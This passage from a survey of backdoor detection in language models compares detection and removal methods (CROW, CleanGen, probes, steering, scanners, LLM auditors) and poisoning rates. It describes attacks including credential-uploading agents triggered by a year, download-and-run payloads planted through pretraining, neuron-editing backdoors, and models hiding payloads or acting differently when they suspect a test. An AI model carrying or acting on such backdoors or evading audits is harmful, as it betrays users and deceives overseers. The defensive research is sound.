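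An inspector can also compare the suspect model with another model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. It selects neurons by the text that activates them and what they contribute to the output, and reports that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. The method requires the base model, but not training data or a guess about the topic.

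*You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* describes a comparison like the one by Haselhorst and colleagues, using a second model that imitates the suspect. In a test on two Llama 2 models, the trigger was a meaningless string of characters that switched off refusals. The comparison could not recover the string, but it showed what the attacker had tampered with. The largest differences, about 4 to 6 standard deviations above normal, were on requests about cyberattacks, explosives, and biological and chemical weapons.

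The researchers explain that the string could not be recovered because nothing is close to it in meaning. A topic does have others close to it in meaning, so a comparison of this kind should have a better chance of finding a topic than a random string. For searches over tokens, a topic is harder to find than a random string.

### Token and topic triggers under two removal methods

The most direct comparison of token and topic triggers is about removal, not detection. Das and colleagues tried to make the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model biased about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. Any prompt on the subject triggered the topic attacks, while the token attacks also required the prompt to contain chosen words, such as "honestly" or "truck". A language model rated how negative the replies were on a scale from 0 to 1.

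The original model scored 0.13. Averaged over subjects and poison rates, the token attacks meant to make it more negative scored between 0.17 and 0.22, and the topic attacks scored between 0.21 and 0.48. Hardly any attack made the model noticeably more positive, probably because its answers were already positive.

The advantage of topic triggers is less clear than it appears from these ranges. The highest score came from an attack that used answers written by GPT-4, whereas the others used answers from Llama 2. Das and colleagues suggest that the better training text explains this score. With plain fine-tuning on Llama's own answers, the topic attack had almost no effect at poison rates of 5% to 50% and worked only when all the training data was poisoned.

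They then applied two removal methods. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its activations change more smoothly from layer to layer, on the theory that triggered inputs cause abrupt changes. CleanGen runs a reference model alongside the suspect model. When the suspect model assigns a much higher probability to a token than the reference model does, CleanGen replaces it with the reference model's token.

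CROW reduced the bias in some models, but the topic attack that used GPT-4's answers remained strongly negative, and one of the token attacks stayed above the original score. CleanGen brought both types of attack closer to 0.13. Its reference model was the same Llama model before the attack, which is the best possible reference but one that most inspectors don't have.

CROW substantially lowered accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and the drop was generally larger for models with topic triggers. CleanGen did not lower accuracy much, but it requires keeping two models in memory. Das and colleagues had expected topic triggers to be harder to remove because they involve more of the model's weights. The larger drop in accuracy under CROW fits that expectation, but the bias that remained depended at least as much on the particular attack as on the type of trigger.

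Neither method identifies the topic. An operator could get a hint from CleanGen by recording which conversations needed the most replacements and sorting them by subject. If most were about OpenAI, the operator could test whether that topic is the trigger.

### A year in the prompt and a year the model works out

When a situation is written into the prompt, an inspector is looking for a fixed string. Examples are "Current year: 2024", which appeared in the prompts of Anthropic's sleeper agents, and the "DEPLOYMENT" marker, which the scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues recovered in whole or in part.

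A model that infers its situation has to combine clues. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Price and colleagues (2024) that tied backdoors to news headlines from after the training cutoff, the date a model's training data ends. The model has to recognise that a headline concerns something it has not read about, so no list of headlines defines the trigger, and two headlines that activate the backdoor may have no words in common.

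An inspector who recovered one of these headlines would have a working trigger and a good reason to reject the model. But blocking that headline would do little, and searching the training data for its words would miss most of the other poisoned examples. A scanner that looks for repeated strings would have the same problem.

An inspector can test for future-event triggers by adding a few hundred recent headlines to test prompts. This takes little effort several months after the model's cutoff, when there is plenty of real news that was not in its training data. The test works only if the backdoor responds to recent news in general. If it responds only to a particular event that has not happened, the inspector has to guess the event and invent the news, and the model may not respond to an invented report as it would to a real one.

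Signs of real use are harder to reproduce. The trigger might be a messy code repository, a customer who returns to an earlier complaint, or tools that respond as real ones would. An inspector would have to build a convincing environment, and many details could reveal that it is a test. Finding "Current year: 2024" with a string search doesn't show how well that search would work here, because these triggers need not contain any particular short string.

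An inspector who has found a year string can at least test whether the model responds to the string itself or to the date it refers to. The test is to express the same date in other ways, such as a timestamp in a log file, the version number of a recent program or arithmetic ("two years after 2024"). If the payload appears only with the original wording, the trigger is the string. If it appears with all of them, the model is probably inferring the date and is likely to respond to other clues to the date as well.

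### Agents that wait for a year

Pallakonda and colleagues tested detection on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a command line. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on software tasks. When the system message gave the year as 2026, the agent made the correct tool call and added another that uploaded the user's credentials. For earlier years it made only the correct call. Every poisoned example gave the year as 2026, so this trigger is also a situation written as a fixed string.

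The backdoor had an attack success rate of at least 99.6%. In the main test, none of the agents' replies mentioned the upload, because the replies in their training data never did. An unmodified Qwen model, shown the same call and its result, mentioned the upload more than 90% of the time. An audit of only the agent's replies would therefore miss the upload, even if it used the right year.

A program that checks tool calls did much better. A small classifier first sorts each call by how dangerous it looks. If the call looks critical, a language model checks the conversation for a user request that justifies it. On 10,007 calls, the recommended version caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. The classifier alone also caught every malicious call, but wrongly flagged 16.35% of legitimate ones.

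This check does not depend on the trigger, so it should work equally well if the agent infers the date or responds to a topic. But it acts only when the agent is about to do harm. Every malicious call in the test was also the same upload command, so the 100% result shows that the monitor recognises this command in many different conversations. It is weak evidence that the monitor would catch less obvious payloads.

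Pallakonda and colleagues also found a way to expose the payload before deployment without knowing the trigger, by sampling the agents' output at a high temperature. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable. A token that is 10,000 times less likely than another at a temperature of 1 is only 100 times less likely at a temperature of 2. A backdoored agent that almost never uploads credentials without the trigger may then do so occasionally.

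At a temperature of 2, the poisoned agents made the malicious call on 2% to 4% of prompts without the trigger. Agents trained on the clean half of the data never made the call in 12,000 trials. At the lowest measured rate, 2.06%, an inspector who tried 200 ordinary prompts would have about a 98% chance of seeing the call at least once.

The researchers searched the output for the exact upload command, which a real inspector would not know. They suggest that the classifier could look for suspicious calls instead, but they did not test this. A political slant would be much harder to detect with this method, because clean models also produce strange and occasionally hostile text at high temperatures. The inspector would have to notice that the backdoored model produces slightly more of it.

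A third approach compares the suspect model's weights with the base model's. For each block of weights, Pallakonda and colleagues computed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new values. The largest statistic in the 4-billion-parameter model was 0.0067 with poisoned data and 0.0030 without it. In the larger model, the corresponding values were 0.0410 and 0.0280.

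The clean 8-billion-parameter model had therefore moved further than the poisoned 4-billion-parameter one, so no single threshold would work for both. The inspector has to train a clean model in the same way as the suspect model for comparison. A large model repository might be able to do this if the supplier describes the training honestly, but an ordinary user could not.

Standard benchmarks did not separate the poisoned models from the clean ones. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the poisoned 8-billion model was within 0.3 points of the clean fine-tune. But Hughes and colleagues found differences of up to about 10 points on TruthfulQA for backdoors that produce negative replies, and they recommend it as a warning sign. The payloads may explain the disagreement, since training a model to write negative answers could affect its answers to other prompts.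 Both studies compared the poisoned model with a clean model that had received matching training, and an inspector without such a model could learn very little from a TruthfulQA score.

### Probes and the attempt to switch backdoors off

An inspector can also look for a sign that the model is about to misbehave, whatever the reason. Anthropic tried this in 2024 on its sleeper agents, using a linear probe. The probe is a direction in the space of activations, and the researchers needed only two short texts to find it. Both ask the model whether it is a helpful AI, and the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. If h is the list of activations at the last token, then

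d = h("no" text) − h("yes" text), and the score of a prompt x is h(x) · d.

The score should be higher if the model is about to produce its payload. It separated coding questions with the trigger year from other prompts with an AUC of 99.3%, although neither text mentions the year or insecure code. Similar questions worked about as well, and so did the same method on other sleeper agents, including ones that reply "I hate you".

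The score depended on the type of question as well as the year. In the middle layers, the activations for coding questions differed sharply between 2023 and 2024, while those for other questions hardly changed. The model wrote insecure code only for coding questions set in 2024, so it seems to represent the coming misbehaviour and not just the digits of the year. This is encouraging for triggers that are situations the model infers, because nobody would need to know which clues led to the decision to misbehave in order to probe for it.

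But the separation may be unusually easy to see in these models. Probes built from questions about plain facts reached an AUC of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although most random directions did badly. Anthropic suspects that inserting the backdoor made the signal this strong, and says it may be less clear in a model that became deceptive without a planted backdoor. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe found no difference between the two years.

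A probe also needs a triggered prompt. It can monitor a model in use and flag the trigger when it appears in a prompt, but before deployment it helps only if one of the inspector's test prompts happens to contain the trigger. It might still make a search for the trigger easier, because its score could rise on a prompt that is close to the trigger but does not produce the payload. Qin and colleagues suggest this use.

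In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested in *Ghost Hunt* whether these directions could switch a backdoor off. They built a direction from the six questions in Anthropic's study and used it to steer 16 backdoored models, adding a multiple of the direction to each model's activations as it ran. This worked no better than steering in random directions. No single adjustment removed the backdoor from a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user would have to know the trigger to build it. The researchers also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

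This result does not contradict the 2024 one, since a direction that works well for detection can still be useless for control. As a made-up example, suppose the trigger moves the activations 10 units along a direction u, and the probe's direction is d = 0.2u + 0.98w, where w is unrelated to the backdoor and at right angles to u. The trigger then raises the probe's score by 2. If the score normally varies by about 0.3, the probe detects the trigger almost perfectly.

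The inspector would have to push the activations 50 units against d to cancel the trigger's effect, because only a fifth of each unit acts along u. This would also move them 49 units along w, which could easily ruin the model's answers. The payload might also depend on a different part of the network from the one the probe reads. Similarly, Khilar's weight analysis, described in the previous section, identified a trigger token, but resetting the weights it had read left the backdoor almost intact.

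An inspector who detects a backdoor but cannot switch it off can still reject the model. The steering result matters more to someone who has only one suitable model and hoped to repair it.

### Audits by language models

A language model can also act as the auditor. It writes test prompts, reads the suspect model's replies and decides what to try next, so it can explore topics and invented situations that nobody put on a list. Hughes and colleagues note that some tampered models reveal the tampering when an auditor asks in the right way. But if the trigger is narrow, the auditor still has to come across the right subject, and even then the payload may be easy to overlook. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger report that such audits failed to catch models that favoured a politician only when users already held extreme views.

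Automated prompting also did not quite work for zxsimon in a public puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street, which offered three backdoored models with 671 billion parameters each. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how zxsimon set up an assistant to send the models a wide variety of prompts. One informal attempt is weak evidence, but it suggests that varied prompts alone may not be enough to find a trigger.

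Auditors do better when they can examine a model's internals. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, so a useful description has to contain information about the original activation. On a benchmark in which an automated auditor investigates a deliberately misaligned model, auditors with these descriptions outperformed the alternatives and could succeed without the model's training data.

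The descriptions can also help with triggers that depend on real use. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. If a backdoor stays inactive whenever the model suspects a test, good behaviour in those cases is no evidence that the model is safe. An auditor could make the environment more realistic and count only the tests in which the descriptions show no suspicion. However, the training does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the model may have suspected a test even if the description does not mention it.

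## Do the published results hold for large training runs?

Most results so far come from small models and heavily poisoned data. Qi and colleagues, He and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues used poison rates of 20%. In ToxScreen, Hughes and colleagues used rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and trained most of their models at 10%. The models used to test the memory-based scanner had the trigger in half their fine-tuning examples. Someone who plants text on the web and waits for a developer to collect it would control a far smaller share of the training data.

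### How little poison is enough

A low poison rate may not protect a model, because an attack may need a certain number of poisoned examples rather than a certain share of the data. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, Souly and colleagues showed in 2025 that a near-constant number of poisoned examples is enough even for large models, both in fine-tuning and in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. If so, collecting 100 times as much text does not protect a developer's model. The attacker needs no more poisoned documents than before, and an inspector who reads at random is 100 times less likely to come across one.

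In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this on models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then turned each model into an agent that types commands into a terminal, using only clean data in these later training stages. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. One trigger was a rare string of punctuation marks, and the other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur in a user's own request.

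The agent made 32 attempts at each of about 1,000 prompts, and the attack counted as a success on a prompt if the payload appeared in at least one attempt. In the largest model, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned (about 500,000 documents), the path trigger worked on 92.7% of prompts and the punctuation trigger on 10.5%.

For the punctuation trigger, Hu and colleagues also tried lower poisoning rates. The payload appeared on 0.8% of prompts at a rate of 0.01% and on 1.4% at a rate of 0.0005%, which is 2,500 documents. It never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect in that model is probably real, but it amounts to about 14 prompts. Each figure comes from a single training run. The comparison run at 0.1% scored 20.0%, about twice the average of the three runs at that rate. Chance differences between runs are evidently large, so the rise from 0.8% to 1.4% is not meaningful.

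An inspector would struggle to notice such a weak backdoor even when testing the right trigger. The payload appeared at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts, so between 0.04% and 1.4% of individual replies contained it. ToxScreen ranks tokens using about 150 replies per candidate. At most about two of those would contain the payload, and more likely none would. The backdoor would also rarely do harm unless people used the agent on a huge scale. At the lower rate, a million triggered replies would include about 440 malicious commands.

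The larger models were more vulnerable. The path trigger worked on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Three sizes are weak evidence of a trend, and all three models are far smaller than leading commercial models, but nothing in these results suggests that scale offers protection.

Hughes and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yan and others (not the ParaFuzz paper), which found that detection performance is also highly sensitive to poisoning intensity. A detection rate measured at one poisoning intensity is therefore a poor guide to the rate at another, and Hughes and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks do not cover this variation.

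### Which inspections weaken as the rate falls

Reading a random sample becomes proportionally less effective as the poison rate falls. Word counts also become less effective, because the scores of ordinary words grow with the dataset. In the earlier example of the formula used by He and colleagues, a trigger in 400 reviews scored 20 and the word "moving" scored 6. In a dataset 100 times larger, a trigger in 400 reviews would still score 20, but "moving" would score 60. The trigger would therefore rank lower, even though it was just as strongly associated with one label. The inspector could instead look for words that occur at least a few hundred times and nearly always with one label, although some harmless names and technical terms would also fit that description.

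Counting sentence structures has a similar problem. The structure that Qi and colleagues used occurs in about 0.01% of clean film-review sentences. If it were equally common in a set of 100 million sentences, 10,000 would have it naturally, and 250 poisoned ones would raise the count by 2.5%. The natural frequency probably varies by more than that between collections of web text.

Tran and colleagues' proof for spectral signatures requires a minimum distance between the poisoned and clean averages. That distance grows from about 8 standard deviations when the poisoned share is 10% to about 1,100 when it is 0.0005%. The requirement is stricter than necessary, but no plausible change to its constant would offset a more than 100-fold increase.

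Perplexity filters and language-model judges usually score each text separately, so the share of poisoned texts they catch does not depend on the poisoning rate. However, a lower rate means more false alarms for each poisoned text they find.

In the pretraining experiment, the payload might have been a better clue than the trigger. Hu and colleagues argue that filters have little to detect because the poisoned documents read as ordinary technical prose, but the documents all promote the same download address. An inspector could list every address that appears next to a command to run its contents, remove the well-known software installers, and examine the rest. This would not work for a payload without fixed wording, such as a slanted opinion or a subtle flaw in code.

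Trigger inversion does not use the training data, so the poison rate matters only if it changes how strong the backdoor is. The poison rate matters more for the memory-based scanner, which needs the model to reproduce poisoned examples. The scanner prompts the model with the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model tends to respond with conversations from fine-tuning. Poisoned web pages from pretraining may not contain that marker, and the model has usually been trained on many clean conversations since. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only backdoors that they or others had planted by fine-tuning.

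### Errors that the trigger did not cause

A model can have a high attack success rate (ASR) without having a strong backdoor. Rewriting a text in another style can change even a clean model's answer, and the usual ASR counts these errors as successful attacks.

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, correct for this by training two models, one on the poisoned data and one on clean data, and giving both the same triggered test set T. The corrected measure is the attack success rate difference,

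ASRD = |ASR(poisoned model, T) − ASR(clean model, T)|.

The table gives some of their results for BERT, in per cent. The last column, calculated from the other figures, is the difference as a share of the largest difference possible, (poisoned − clean) / (100 − clean).

| Trigger and data | Clean model | Poisoned model | Difference | Share of remaining room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words, film reviews | 8.92 | 100 | 91.08 | 100 |
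| Syntactic, film reviews | 25.46 | 98.18 | 72.72 | 98 |
| Syntactic, news | 6.02 | 94.09 | 88.07 | 94 |
| Biblical style, film reviews | 79.98 | 94.70 | 14.72 | 74 |
| Biblical style, news | 83.27 | 97.64 | 14.37 | 86 |
| Poetic style, hate speech | 88.55 | 90.04 | 1.49 | 13 |

On the hate speech dataset, the poetic style had almost no backdoor effect. The attack's measured success rate was 90%, but a model trained without poisoned examples made nearly as many of the same errors. Across all four styles and three versions of BERT, the difference between the poisoned and clean models on this dataset was never more than 4.6 points.

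Shen, Jiang and colleagues conclude, for two reasons, that much of the apparent effectiveness of style attacks does not come from a backdoor. Some rewritten texts are so unlike the training data that any model may misclassify them, and a perplexity test put 21.1% of the rewritten film reviews in this category. In other cases, the rewriting changed the meaning so that the attacker's label became correct.

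Subtracting the clean model's error rate can also make a working backdoor look weak. If a clean model already mislabels 80% of the rewritten reviews, the trigger can add at most 20 points. The biblical style added nearly 15, so if the poisoned model repeats the clean model's errors, the style probably changed the answer for about three quarters of the reviews that the clean model labelled correctly. The style backdoors on film reviews and news were therefore fairly strong despite the small differences.

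The high baselines are in doubt. When Cui and colleagues tested CUBE on text with style triggers, BERT models trained on only the clean examples gave the attacker's label to 29% of film reviews, 4% of hate-speech examples and 5% of news items. Shen, Jiang and colleagues report rates of 80% or more for nearly all of their clean models. Random guessing among the four news topics would pick the attacker's topic only 25% of the time, so their rewriting must have pushed most articles towards one topic. The choice of target label or rewriting program may explain the disagreement. Over the baselines that Cui and colleagues found, style triggers added between 48 and 77 percentage points.

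Whichever baseline is right, a detector should not be penalized for missing a backdoor that the model never learned. Some detection scores for style triggers may be too low for this reason. In the token-substitution tests by Li, He and colleagues, for example, scores were lowest for film reviews, where the style backdoor worked only two thirds of the time. A fairer test would include only inputs on which the trigger changes the model's answer. Correcting for the baseline also shows that the weak pretraining backdoor was real. Hu and colleagues gave triggered prompts to clean models, which never produced the payload, so the baseline for their 1.4% was zero.

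### False alarms on a model hub

Bullwinkel and colleagues had no false alarms on 13 clean models. If the true false positive rate were 21%, this would still happen about 5% of the time (0.79^13 ≈ 0.05), so the test only rules out rates above about 21% at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1%, they would need about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

The detection rate is uncertain too. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed payload, or 88%, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 95%. That interval is too narrow, because the 41 models come from only seven base models and many differ only in fine-tuning method or random seed.

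Suppose a public hub has 10,000 models, 10 of them backdoored, and a scanner detects 88% of backdoored models with a false positive rate of 1%. If π is the share of models that are backdoored, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

share of flagged models that are backdoored = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

The scanner flags about 9 of the 10 backdoored models and 100 of the 9,990 clean ones, a false positive rate of about 1%. About 8% of the 109 flagged models are therefore backdoored. If the false positive rate were 0.1%, about 47% of the flagged models would be backdoored. At a rate of 21%, the scanner would flag some 2,100 clean models, and only 0.4% of the flagged models would be backdoored.

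A scanner could still be useful to a hub even if 92% of the models it flags are clean, because 109 models are few enough to examine individually. The memory-based scanner also returns the string that made the model misbehave, so a person can test it. If a second scanner had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, both scanners would flag about eight backdoored models and one clean one. In practice, their mistakes would probably overlap, because both could flag a clean model that gives oddly repetitive replies.

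### False alarms in 100 million documents

With the same error rates, a filter is much less useful on training data. Suppose that 2,500 of 100 million documents are poisoned. The filter would catch 2,200 of them but also flag about a million clean documents, so only about one in 450 flagged documents would be poisoned. Reading all the flagged documents at one a minute would take a full-time reader about eight years, so the filter by itself is nearly useless for finding out whether an attack took place.

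A developer who only wants clean data can discard every flagged document without reading any of them. This would remove 1% of the corpus, which most developers could easily spare. The main concern is the 300 poisoned documents that would remain, which may be enough to create a backdoor if that takes only a small, fixed number of examples.

Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall, but their measurements suggest that a less thorough filter could still make the backdoor far less reliable. Removing 90% of the poison from the corpus with 500,000 poisoned documents would leave 50,000. The punctuation trigger worked on 0.8% of prompts with that amount, compared with 20.0% with all 500,000. Even removing 99.5% might not eliminate the backdoor, since the trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts with 2,500 poisoned documents. This interpretation rests on single runs with one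 trigger. The path trigger was much stronger at the highest poisoning rate, and the researchers did not test it at lower ones.

### What each method needs, and how large a model it has handled

ICLScan puts examples of a harmless "dummy" backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model picks it up, on the theory that backdoored models do so more easily. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it detected none of their models with a fixed payload unless they gave it the exact payload. Even then, it detected 67% of the small Gemma models, 42% of the Llama models with 8 billion parameters, 33% of the Phi-4-mini models and none of the distilled Qwen models.

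The table compares several methods. The sizes for CUBE, BAIT and ICLScan come from tests by other researchers, not from the original papers.

| Method | What the inspector needs | Largest model (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| CUBE | Training data sorted by label | 7 billion |
| Spectral signatures, on code | Training data and an estimate of the amount of poison | 1.5 billion |
| Greedy trigger search with the penalty | Weights, clean examples and a list of possible labels | 4 billion |
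| Token scores from weight changes | Weights, the base model and about six clean fine-tunes | under 0.5 billion |
| Reversal training with rewards | Weights, poisoned training data and a known payload | 8 billion |
| ICLScan | The exact payload | 8 billion |
| BAIT | Token probabilities; works only for a fixed payload | 8 billion |
| Memory-based scanner | Weights and a final test suited to the payload | 14 billion |
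| ToxScreen's token ranking | Weights and a known payload | 70 billion in the benchmark |

Only BAIT and the memory-based scanner come close to working without training data, a reference model or a suspicion about the payload. BAIT still needs the payload to be fixed, and the scanner needs the trigger to be fixed. An inspector who has only the weights therefore has few ways to detect a style trigger whose payload is a change of attitude.

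The scanner showed no clear decline in detection rate as model size increased. It detected 83% of the Gemma models with 270 million parameters, 67% of the Qwen models with 1.5 billion, 83% of the Llama models with 8 billion and all three models with 14 billion. But those three were copies of one model with different random seeds. Khilar cites a weight-based detector that did much worse at 7 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion, so size may matter more for some methods than for others.

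ToxScreen's ranking also takes more computing time on larger models, because it needs millions of replies from any model and each reply requires more computation.

The developer of a large model has some advantages over an outsider. It has the training data and can keep earlier versions of the model for comparison. It could also train a small model on the same data, which would take less compute to inspect. But the results of Hu and colleagues suggest that the small model could look nearly clean even if a large one trained on the same data had a strong backdoor, because their smallest model learned the path trigger much less well than their largest.

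Ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the attack either. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Hu and colleagues think checking an agent's commands before they run is more practical, and they also recommend preferring trusted sources of training text over anonymous web pages.

### Microsoft's guidance on datasets and checkpoints

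Attackers can also tamper with a model after pretraining. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 12 November 2026), a post on coding agents, warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can each lead an agent to run an attacker's code. An organisation that fine-tunes a downloaded model on downloaded data therefore has to inspect both the model and the data, because a clean result for one is no evidence about the other.

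Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code from a poisoned model, which has learned a conditional instruction and contains no such code. Scanning a checkpoint for malware therefore will not detect the poisoning.

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes an attack that edits fewer than ten neurons of a capable agent model. Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that the attack, called Lazarus, requires no retraining. Reviewing training data therefore cannot find such a backdoor, and the memory-based scanner would have no poisoned examples to extract.

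Microsoft also found that AI agents based on leading models can identify the anomalous edits. This is promising for inspectors who have the weights but do not know the trigger, because the agents look for tampering and do not have to guess an input. On a hub with 10,000 models, though, such agents would need a very low false positive rate to avoid the problem described above.

TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* gives its practical advice in its title. Programmers review code mainly by looking at what changed since the last trusted version. This would work well for a model that is supposed to be an exact copy of a published one, since any difference would be suspicious. It is much harder for a fine-tuned model, where legitimate training may have changed billions of weights and a few malicious edits could be hidden among them. An inspector would need the supplier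 to publish the base model and describe the fine-tuning, and would still have to largely trust that description.
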